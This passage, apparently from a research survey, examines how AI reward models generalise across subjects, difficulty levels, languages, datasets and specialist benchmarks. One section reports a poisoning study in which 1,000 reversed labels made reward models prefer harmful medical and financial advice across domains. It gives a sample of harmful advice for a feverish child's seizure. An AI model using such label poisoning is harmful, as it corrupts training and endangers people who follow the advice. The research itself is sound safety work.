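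Other recent gains outside the training subjects are small. *RM-OPD* (2026) covers generative reward models trained in three specialist domains. Training a separate model for each domain and then combining them raised accuracy on RM-Bench's chat pairs from 59.4% to 61.0%. Training one model on all three domains together lowered it to 58.1%.

Results for process reward models are similar. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on artificial symbolic problems improved the detection of errors in maths. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The paper calls this a weak signal. *VersaPRM* (2025) tested six maths-trained process reward models on questions from 14 college subjects, including law and history, and presents the results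 as limitations of training on maths alone.

### From easy problems to hard ones

If people can judge only the easier problems in a field, a reward model trained on their judgements has to stay accurate on harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models do this on MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained the models on levels 1 to 3, using labels that mark individual steps as right or wrong, and used them on levels 4 and 5.

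One test used the reward model to help choose among many sampled solutions. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting gives more weight to solutions with higher scores. Weighted voting consistently did better, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems, even though the reward model had not been trained on any of them. With 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy solved 52.5% of the full test set.

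The benefit was much smaller when Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 12.2% of the hard problems. Training on easy problems, with a reward for correct final answers, raised this to 14.1%. Adding the process reward model, along with hard questions for it to score, raised it to 14.9%. Judging by the reported percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the last increase is about two problems.

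The results also depended on the training algorithm. In a version with automatically generated step labels, the policy started at 14.9% on hard problems. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised this to 16.0% when the training included hard questions. A repeated form of DPO lowered it to 10.7%.

Results for programming were more encouraging. A reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems solved from 0% to 3%, or only three of the 100 in the test.

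*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) tests reward models on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH beat a similar-sized Skywork model on two sets of olympiad-level problems. But such models can still do poorly at that level. In the same comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 70.8 on school word problems, 53.6 on MATH, and only 22.9 and 21.0 on the olympiad sets.

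A score may fall because transfer failed or because the new problems are too hard for the model to judge. Olympiad proofs, for example, may be too hard even for a model trained on them. Dividing by T, as Clymer and colleagues do, would separate the two explanations, but it requires reliable labels for the hard problems.

### From one language to another

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on real human ratings in one language and used them to improve responses in another. The experiments covered summaries in six languages and conversations in three. In the best cases, human judges preferred the improved responses to those of the original policy more than 70% of the time.

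An AI judge gave a broader but less direct measure, covering all 30 combinations of two different languages. Summaries chosen by best-of-n won 58.8% of comparisons on average, where 50% would mean no improvement. Machine-translating the ratings and training a new reward model on them instead gave 57.5%.

A reward model trained on ratings in another language sometimes worked better than one trained on ratings in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch protects against over-optimisation. If ratings of Spanish summaries happen to favour certain Spanish words, a policy that writes Spanish can raise its score by using those words. A reward model trained on English ratings might overrate certain English words instead, but a policy that writes Spanish would rarely use them. Wu and colleagues found only slight support for this explanation. Word counts accounted for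 65% of the variation in scores when reward models scored text in the language they were trained on, and 63% when they scored text in another.

The reward models behind these gains were not very accurate. For conversations, some did worse than a rule based only on which response was longer. They agreed with that rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone. Disagreement between people explains part of the low accuracy, since two human judges agree on only about two thirds of such comparisons. Accuracy in the target language also poorly predicted which source language would improve the responses most (rank correlation 0.1).

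The human judgements make it unlikely that the gains exist only in the reward model's scores, but the original raters and the final judges could share a bias, such as one towards length.

Wu and colleagues assume that a good summary in English remains good when translated into Spanish. They expect transfer to weaken for tasks that depend on culture, and they tested only languages with relatively plentiful data, so their results provide little evidence about transfer to a case like Swahili poetry.

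### When transfer works, and what average accuracy hides

In the successful cases, the underlying language model could already handle the new material, and the features that distinguished good responses in training also distinguished them in the test. For example, an invalid step in algebra is invalid at any difficulty, and a summary that leaves out the main point is bad in Turkish as well as in English.

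In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also accurate and sounds like a helpful person. Transfer becomes unreliable when these features separate. For example, when a prompt asks for a wrong answer, a response can't be both obedient and accurate, and the training data do little to teach the reward model to put obedience first. How different two subjects seem is a poor guide to whether transfer will work. It worked between Python and US history, which have little in common, but a few words about a $100 reward were enough to cause failures on simple instructions.

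A few examples from the new kind of task can help, as the theory of connectivity suggests. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target task, accuracy rose sharply on some shifts, including one that tests sycophancy. But in another shift, the better response was always the shorter one in the original training data and always the longer one in the test, and the reward model still relied on length when 10% of its training examples contradicted that rule.

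Average accuracy can hide such failures when the pairs that cause them are a small part of the test. Suppose a reward model is right on 88% of ordinary pairs but only 13% of pairs with a tempting wrong answer. If 5% of the test pairs have a tempting wrong answer, the model's overall accuracy is 84%, the same as for the transfer from Python to US history.

Optimisation makes the rare cases more common. If 5% of a policy's responses contain a tempting error, a best-of-16 sample has a 56% chance of including at least one such response, and the reward model may well score it highest. Clymer and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model used to train a policy must generalise well in the worst case, not only on average.

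CodeScaler shows that a modest difference in reward models' average accuracy can lead to a larger difference in the policies they train. On RM-Bench's code pairs, it scored only 3.3 points higher than Skywork's reward model. But when Zhu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model, the average score on four programming benchmarks was 38.6% with CodeScaler and 29.3% with Skywork. Part of the gap came from safeguards in CodeScaler's training set-up, which give invalid code a reward of zero. With the same safeguards, Skywork's average rises to about 32%, still more than 6 points below CodeScaler's.

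## Experiments that change or narrow the ratings

A reward model trained on one developer's ratings may predict another's poorly, even if both developers asked their raters which answer was more helpful.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on six public preference datasets. Anthropic Helpful (one half of HH-RLHF), HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback concern helpfulness, while Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL concern harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the other two in its group. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on each helpfulness dataset's own labels.

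| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each test set, the model trained on the matching dataset did best. Models trained on the other datasets scored 4 to 12 percentage points lower.

The loss was smaller for harmlessness, averaging 2.0 points across Llama and Qwen models, against 8.4 for helpfulness. Sometimes there was no loss. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs, the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89%, while those trained on Anthropic Harmless and RAIL scored 93% and 96%. Training on ratings from another source can therefore predict a dataset's labels better than training on the dataset's own ratings.

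### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the labels are also unreliable, as they might be if people had to judge work beyond their own ability. Their method, weak-to-strong training, uses a small model in place of the people. They first trained a teacher of 1 to 2 billion parameters on half of a dataset with its original labels, known as gold labels. For each pair in the other half, the teacher then estimated the probability that one response was better than the other. A student with 8 billion parameters learned from these estimates alone. For comparison, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on the gold labels.

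A student's gain is its accuracy minus its teacher's, calculated on the original dataset and on each new one. With HelpSteer3 as the original dataset, a Llama student scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3 and its teacher 74.03%, a gain of 1.71 points. On Anthropic Helpful, the student scored 54.42% and the teacher 52.96%, a gain of 1.46 points. The *net transfer score* is the gain on the new dataset minus any accuracy lost relative to the teacher on the original one. A variant that encourages confident predictions gained 8.06 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 2.12 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3, for a net score of 5.94.

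These measures can make a poor reward model look successful. A gain of 1.46 points counts as positive transfer, yet an accuracy of 54% is barely above chance. An older measure can mislead even more. It divides the student's gain over the teacher by the gap between the teacher and the gold-trained model. For Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, that gap was 0.08 points, so a gain of 1.23 points gave a score of 1,537.5%.

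Comparing the student with a model trained on the new dataset's own gold labels is more useful. On Anthropic Helpful, such a model scores 72.64%, which is 18.22 points higher than the student. A model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scores 60.98%, also on Anthropic Helpful. So 11.66 of the 18.22 points come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic Helpful, and the other 6.56 come from using the teacher's labels instead of gold ones.

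This case is unusually bad. Over all 24 combinations of model family, source and target, the plain version of weak-to-strong training fell 6.37 points short on average. Using gold labels on the same pairs removed 1.15 of those points, less than a fifth of the shortfall, and left the other 5.22.

The 5.22-point shortfall has no single known cause, because prompts, response styles and raters all change at once. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, whereas UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect disagreement between raters rather than extrapolation error. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these causes. Researchers could separate them by asking both groups of raters to judge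 the same pairs.

### Anchoring a reward model to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls a model's internal features towards the quirks of that dataset, and away from the more general features it learned in pretraining. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model and penalises differences from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × D

D is the average squared difference between the two models' internal states in the last layer, over the tokens of both responses. The researchers set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.0001. This penalty limits changes in how a reward model represents a response, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, which limits changes in what a policy writes.

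Anchoring reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, entirely by reducing the part due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. The other 5.22 points are fixed by definition, because they come from comparing gold-trained models with each other. The experiment gives no direct evidence that anchoring helps when the labels are already good.

The effect also varied from case to case. With HelpSteer3 as the training data and Anthropic Helpful as the test data, anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy from 54% to 61% but lowered the Qwen student's from 59.4% to 56.8%, below the Qwen teacher's accuracy.

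Simpler restrictions, such as stopping training early, gave smaller improvements overall. Penalising changes in the weights instead of the internal states worked better on UltraFeedback (9.03 points above the teacher, against 7.93 with anchoring) but worse on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19). In a small practical test, anchored models were also better at picking the best of four UltraFeedback responses. For the model trained on HelpSteer3, the success rate rose from 45.2% to 48.9%.

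The evidence for the proposed explanation is mixed. Le and colleagues froze the internal features of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear layer to HelpSteer3's gold labels. This layer correctly predicted 60% of Anthropic Helpful's labels with anchored features and 55% without anchoring, but on UltraFeedback the difference was less than 1 percentage point. An anchoring penalty 100 times stronger kept the features closer to the originals but never improved accuracy, so preserving pretrained features is not enough by itself.

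### A thousand reversed ratings in one domain

The reward models trained on these datasets each learned from thousands of varied pairs. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used only 1,000 pairs from a single domain, either medical or financial advice, and reversed their labels. They used these pairs to further train the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

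In each pair, one response gave sound advice and the other gave plausible but harmful advice, and the label marked the harmful one as better. One prompt came from a parent whose two-year-old had just had a first seizure during a fever. The sound response advised taking the child to a doctor that day, while the harmful one said there was usually no need to rush to hospital.

The researchers then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight domains. For the Llama version, the table shows how often harmful advice scored higher than sound advice, and the average difference between their scores (sound minus harmful).

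| Extra training | All eight domains | Medical | Home safety | Relationships | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37.1 |
| Polite medical advice | 9.5% | 22% | 11% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 99% | 100% | 55% | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 97% | 100% | 90% | −3.6 |

Reversed medical labels raised the preference for harmful advice from 0% to an average of 86% across the seven other domains, and reversed financial labels raised it to 97%. (For the financial version's average over all eight domains, another table in the paper gives 95.5% instead of 97.6%.)

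Training on the 1,000 pairs produced a preference for harmful advice that extended beyond medicine, even though the new ratings cover only medicine. A model could also have fitted the pairs by learning to rate harmful advice higher in medicine and lower everywhere else.

That preference was narrower than a preference for harm in general. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the overall score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical training and to 79.0% after the financial training. Accuracy in the safety category fell more, from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8% respectively, but most safety judgements were still correct.

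Puri and Prakash also tested pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions. The medical version scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of these pairs and the financial version in 37%. The rates were highest for a question about a husband (69% and 90%) and lowest for one about historical figures (0% and 3%). The reward models may therefore have learned to favour bad advice that resembles the training examples in tone and purpose.

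### A preference for politeness also spread

The control experiment matters as much, because it rewarded politeness, which real raters might well prefer. Puri and Prakash trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labeled better. Before this training, the Llama version scored the politer response higher in 40% of such pairs.

After training that changed only a small set of added weights, the model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none. The rate was 22% in medicine and between 2% and 13% in the other domains. Training all the model's weights instead raised the rate to 19.4% overall and 40% in medicine.

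The gap between sound and harmful advice shrank in every domain, from an average of 37.1 points to 3.0. The average gap also shrank relative to its standard deviation, from 2.8 times before the politeness training to 1.3 times afterwards. Dividing every score by the same number would have left this ratio and every ranking unchanged. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 9% of them would fall below zero after the training, which is close to the observed error rate.

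The shrinkage came from a change in the model's internal states at the last token, which determine its scores. The states for a sound and a harmful response to the same prompt were about 28° apart in the original Llama version and about 4° apart after any of the three kinds of extra training. During training on harmful advice, most of this change happened within the first 10 of 63 steps, when the model still preferred sound advice in over 90% of pairs. Puri and Prakash conclude that narrow training itself causes the shrinkage, and that whether the ranking then reverses depends on whether the labels are harmful.

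The politer responses were also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words, and often left out possible causes that the other response named. The harmful responses in the test also hedged more and were more reassuring. The politeness training may have taught the model to score reassurance above detail, which would raise the scores of harmful advice in every domain. Consistent with this, the correlation between score gaps and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. On the open-ended questions, the control model gave the harmful answer the higher score in only 0.1% of pairs.

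This explanation resembles a systematic rater bias that spreads to unrated domains. However, language models wrote all the pairs and no person rated them for this study, so the results do not show how often real ratings would have this effect. The same method also generated the training and test prompts, which may have made transfer easier.

The order of training matters too. Puri and Prakash gave the model the 1,000 pairs on their own, after all its other training. If a developer mixed them into the original 26 million pairs, they would make up about 0.004% of the data and might have no visible effect. The study is a single preprint that covers two reward models from one developer, mostly with one training run per setting. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered models.

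Puri and Prakash also used DPO to train the underlying language models on the same reversed pairs. The Llama model's preference for harmful advice rose from 25% to about 70%, and the Qwen model's from 22.5% to only about 30%. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but they measured the two kinds of model differently. For the language models, they compared the average probability of each response's tokens. They did not subtract the frozen copy's probability, which is part of computing an implicit reward.

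### Changing the wording of the responses

Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards more directly. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, using the same six language models, then tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. They also tested them on maths and code.

| Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
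|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Rewording the responses alone lowered the explicit reward models' accuracy by almost 9 points. They were still more accurate than the implicit models on reworded responses, but 10 points less accurate than the implicit models on maths and code. The implicit models therefore have more trouble with unfamiliar wording than with unfamiliar subjects.

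In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were about 2% accurate, so they almost always preferred disagreement.

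An implicit reward depends on the probability of particular tokens. When training makes one word more likely at some point in a response, other words, including its synonyms, become less likely there. An explicit reward depends on an internal state that represents the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar states. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed internal features, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it never saw in training.

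*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* tests changes in prompts and responses separately. In the prompt test, reward models trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts were tested on summaries of news articles. In the response test, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 models wrote new answers. Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones in both tests.

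In a broader set of experiments with mixed changes, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data. According to the paper, the implicit models lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. These tests covered chat, instructions and summaries but not maths or code as separate subjects, so they do not contradict the advantage that Razin and colleagues found in those subjects.

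Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models only on maths problems, and neither kind transferred well to chat and code. The explicit models scored 50.5% there and the implicit ones 51.7%, both close to chance. Unlike CodeScaler, these models started from ordinary language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Transfer from Python to US history did succeed in GENIES, so success on one pair of subjects is weak evidence about another.

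### Changed responses and misplaced confidence

Changes to the responses can affect a reward model more than changes to the prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model on English summaries that people had compared, then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

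| Text translated | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures the mismatch between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy. If the model predicts an 80% chance that raters prefer one response in each of 100 pairs, it should be right about 80 times. Translating the responses increased this error, while translating the prompts slightly reduced it.

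LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. Small changes to the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident, but large changes reduced its confidence too. Confidence may therefore be least useful as a warning when responses are only slightly unfamiliar.

Even random prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than the researchers expected. The prompt in this task contains the text to be summarized, so the model must have scored many summaries without using the source text. It could therefore give a high score to a fluent summary that misstates the facts.

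The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the overall level of the two scores. Given one translated and one original example, this method identified the translated one about 73% of the time for responses and 63% for prompts, where chance is 50%. The result may be modest because the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores.

These experiments do not test changes of style on their own, which LeVine and colleagues leave to future work. Translation can also introduce errors, and once many words are random, the original preference may no longer apply. The reward model was small and dates from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. However, Liu and colleagues report that on reasoning tasks, reward models can also lose accuracy when the format of the reasoning changes.

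### Values that come from the base model

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models on the same small dataset, changing only the base model, and found large differences in performance. The paper cautions that a larger dataset might change the result for some models.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models' values by having them score single words as answers. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

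The researchers extended the test to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompt. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead, so it is unlikely that the reward models give some words high scores whatever the question.

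To trace the difference to the base models, the researchers used the formula for implicit rewards. They treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma after preference training, and calculated which words that imaginary training would have rewarded. For each word, the score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. "Freedom" came out highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" came out lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and the gap usually grew with model size.

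The researchers then trained their own reward models on two preference datasets that share no examples, and described the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable". The base model therefore appears to determine some of the scores that the ratings do not. If two reward models predict that the same raters would choose different words, at least one prediction must be wrong.

One-word answers to abstract questions are an unusual test, since raters mostly compare full responses to practical requests. It is unclear how much the inherited difference would affect scores for a page of career advice, where accuracy and clarity also matter. A direct test would give each reward model pairs of equally accurate answers, one stressing independence and the other stressing relationships, and compare the model's choices with its raters' choices.

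## Benchmark results in specialist and thinly rated fields

A reward-model benchmark contains prompts, each with several responses, one of which is the best. The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the best response highest. Researchers have built such benchmarks for law, medicine and science, which ordinary preference data probably cover thinly. Because developers publish so little about their ratings, a benchmark can show how accurately a reward model scores responses in a field, but not how far the model had to generalise beyond the domains its ratings covered.

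### Who decides which response is better

*RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. *RewardBench 2* is harder, with one good response and three bad ones per prompt. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages that people wrote to chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The method for determining the right answer varies across its six domains.

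| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise | Basis for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the rule |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution | A majority vote, then a manual check |
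| Safety | 450 | The right decision to help or refuse | Rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | The response that stays on topic | Bad responses written to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | All of several equally good answers | Manual checks |

In the factuality domain, a reward model gets no credit for spotting an error that both language models missed.

Chance accuracy is 50% with two candidates and 25% with four, so accuracies from the two formats are not comparable. Suppose a reward model's score for each response equals the response's quality plus normally distributed noise, and the three bad responses are equally bad. A model that is right on 70% of pairs would then pick the best of four responses about 47% of the time, and one that is right on 83% would do so about 66% of the time.

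The choice of domains also affects overall scores. The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the unweighted average of six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because it does not suit judges that have to choose one best response. Without Ties, the top model's lead over the second in RewardBench 2's table grows from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

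That top model is the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with an average of 84.1%. It scored 98% on focus and 97% on safety, but only 78% on maths and 66% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scored 90% on maths but 81% on focus. The table dates from 2025 and leaves out the strongest judges of 2026.

Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agree less well for other developers' reward models than for those the researchers trained themselves, perhaps because developers had tuned their models to the older test. A good average can also hide serious faults. The thousand reversed medical ratings in Puri and Prakash's experiment lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only about 5 points.

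### Law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote the rubrics, and a set of rules or a language model scored the answers. The researchers kept a pair only if one answer scored clearly higher and a human annotator agreed that it was better.

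| Judge | Type | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | General language model | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General language model | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General language model | 67.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the most reliable legal judges and that general preferences "hardly transfer" to law. The first conclusion fits the table, but the second is too strong because the fine-tuned reward models are much smaller than Claude or GPT-5.5. Each Skywork reward model did slightly better than the general model of the same size and family, by 2.5 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Llama.

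The gap between the two Skywork models is larger, with the Qwen version 7.3 points ahead of the Llama version. The most likely reason is that Qwen is stronger in Chinese law or in the Chinese language. On RewardBench 2, the Llama version leads with 84.1% to the Qwen version's 78.4%, so a developer who chose a legal reward model by its general score would have picked the one that is worse at law.

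Disagreement between annotators also limits how much the top scores mean. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed about 84% of the time, excluding ties. Claude's 87% is already near that level, so a higher score might not mean better legal judgement.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, studied a narrower skill. The judge sees a question, some legal passages and two responses. It should prefer the response that the passages support, or a refusal if the passages do not contain the answer. Their benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench, but its labels came from language models.

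One of the tests used 500 yes/no questions about US housing law. The baseline judge was Ministral-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and the answer to which it assigned the higher probability counted as its choice. It chose "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no. The average of the two rates is 50%, the same as guessing. Its overall accuracy was 54% because slightly more than half of the correct answers were yes, not because it had a weak ability to judge.

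Franzone and colleagues then trained it with DPO on preference pairs about staying within the supplied passages. Most pairs covered general subjects, and the rest covered criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Accuracy changed to 61% on "yes" questions and 74% on "no" questions, so some of the skill carried over to another country's law. On 117 US bar exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56% to 61%, which could be due to chance.

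Skywork-Reward-8B, a dedicated reward model, had a similar one-sided preference. On a general benchmark of the same skill, it scored a justified refusal above an unsupported answer in only 2% of about 50 pairs. It may have learned from chat ratings that an answer is nearly always better than a refusal, but the study did not test this.

### Medicine and science

Reward models have scored close to chance on graduate-level science questions. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled many answers to the same question from one language model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Nine trained reward models scored the correct answer higher in 53–59% of pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and in 63–79% of pairs from the MATH competition problems. These models are two years old, but the results show how much one reward model's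 accuracy can vary between technical subjects.

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested long answers to scientific and medical questions. A language model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and the answer written with the document counted as better.

| Judge | Scientific | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 44% |
| GPT-4o with tools for finding evidence | 59% | 53% |
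| RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model | 55% | 52% |
| RM-R1 after training on similar pairs | 73% | 65% |
| OpenReward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools | 90% | 91% |

Access to evidence helped, and training on the same kind of pair helped much more. But the labels record how each answer was written, not a person's judgement of which was better. DeepSeek-V3.1 preferred the answer written with the document in only 33% of the medical pairs. A judge that simply lacked medical knowledge would score about 50%, so either something about the other answers misled the model or some of them were better. Training on such pairs could also teach a model to recognise signs that the writer had a document, which would inflate the 91%.

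*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests judgements of individual steps in medical reasoning. Med-PRM-Reward, a specialised process reward model, was 57% and 60% accurate in two of the benchmark's categories. In both, it was right on about 84% of the negative steps but only 41% of the positive ones, which suggests that it rejects too many sound steps. As with the housing questions, the errors lean strongly in one direction, and overall accuracy does not show this.

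Huang and colleagues also cite AgentRewardBench (2025), a benchmark that tests automatic evaluations of AI agents' actions on websites.

### Missing knowledge or failed transfer

A low score in law could mean that the base model has not learned the relevant statutes, in which case the developer needs a better base model or a source of legal information. It could also mean that general ratings trained the reward model to give more weight to something else, such as a confident tone, than to legal accuracy, in which case the developer needs ratings from lawyers.

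The elicitation measure from GENIES (accuracy after training on other subjects, divided by accuracy after training on the new one) helps separate these explanations. But if legal training does not raise accuracy, the legal ratings might be too few or too noisy. Giving the judge a correct reference answer is a second test, because it supplies knowledge without training.

Huang and colleagues ran both tests on Qwen3-8B. They built 39,000 legal training pairs, using GPT-5.2 and reference answers to choose the better response in each.

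| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| Prompted, with no further training | 75.7% |
| Scalar reward model trained on general preferences (Skywork) | 78.1% |
| Scalar reward model trained on legal pairs | 73.0% |
| Generative reward model trained on legal pairs | 79.0% |
| Prompted and given a reference answer | 82.3% |

For the two scalar models, elicitation is 78.1 / 73.0, or 107%. A value above 100% means that legal training did not reach the base model's limit, which is unsurprising given that Skywork's developers used hundreds of times as many pairs. The table therefore contains no evidence that general preferences failed to transfer. The reference answer raised accuracy by 6.6 points, more than either kind of legal training did, which suggests that missing knowledge was the bigger problem.

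This reading has limits. With an older base model, Qwen2.5-7B, training a scalar reward model on only 6,000 legal pairs raised accuracy from 65.8% to 73.0%, while providing a reference answer raised it to 71.1%. Reference answers also make the task easier, because a judge can match conclusions without following the legal argument, so the gain from them probably overstates how much knowledge was missing.

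Legal knowledge alone is not enough to judge legal writing well. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, correctly judged 84% of the pairs on legal knowledge but only 55% of those on legal writing. Qwen3-8B scored 76% and 71% respectively.

The training experiments in *RewardBench 2* also suggest that the main limit on reward models' performance differs between fields. The base model mattered most in maths, where reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion. The choice of preference data made a clear difference for factuality and safety.

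A cleaner test would train two reward models from the same base model on equal numbers of expert-labelled pairs, one on general pairs and the other on legal pairs. Researchers would then test each model with and without reference answers. If the legal model did better only without them, its training had mainly supplied knowledge. If it did better even with them, the general model had not learned from its ratings how lawyers judge an answer.

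### A test of varied preferences

Another low score comes from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. The score has little to do with unfamiliar subjects. For each of 1,097 items, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each make one of the responses the best fit. For example, one prompt requests a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

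The best of 24 model configurations chose the right one of four responses 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. Under the simple noise model described earlier, the change of format accounts for most of this gap, since a reward model that is right on 70% of pairs would pick the best of four about 47% of the time. Zhou and Li instead take the gap between such figures as a sign that pairwise accuracy does not carry over to choosing the best of several responses.

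Reward models did worse on reasoning prompts than on chat. The researchers had checked the maths and code responses for correctness, so the candidates differed mainly in style, and the weaker results do not show that the models lacked mathematical knowledge. The researchers suggest that differences are harder to detect in proofs and programs, which leave less room for stylistic variation.

Rewording the prompt often changed the ranking. The best scalar model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model asked to write out a full ranking kept the same order only 16% of the time, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Since language models wrote all the prompts and responses, it is unclear whether real users' requests would give the same results.

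### What a benchmark score predicts

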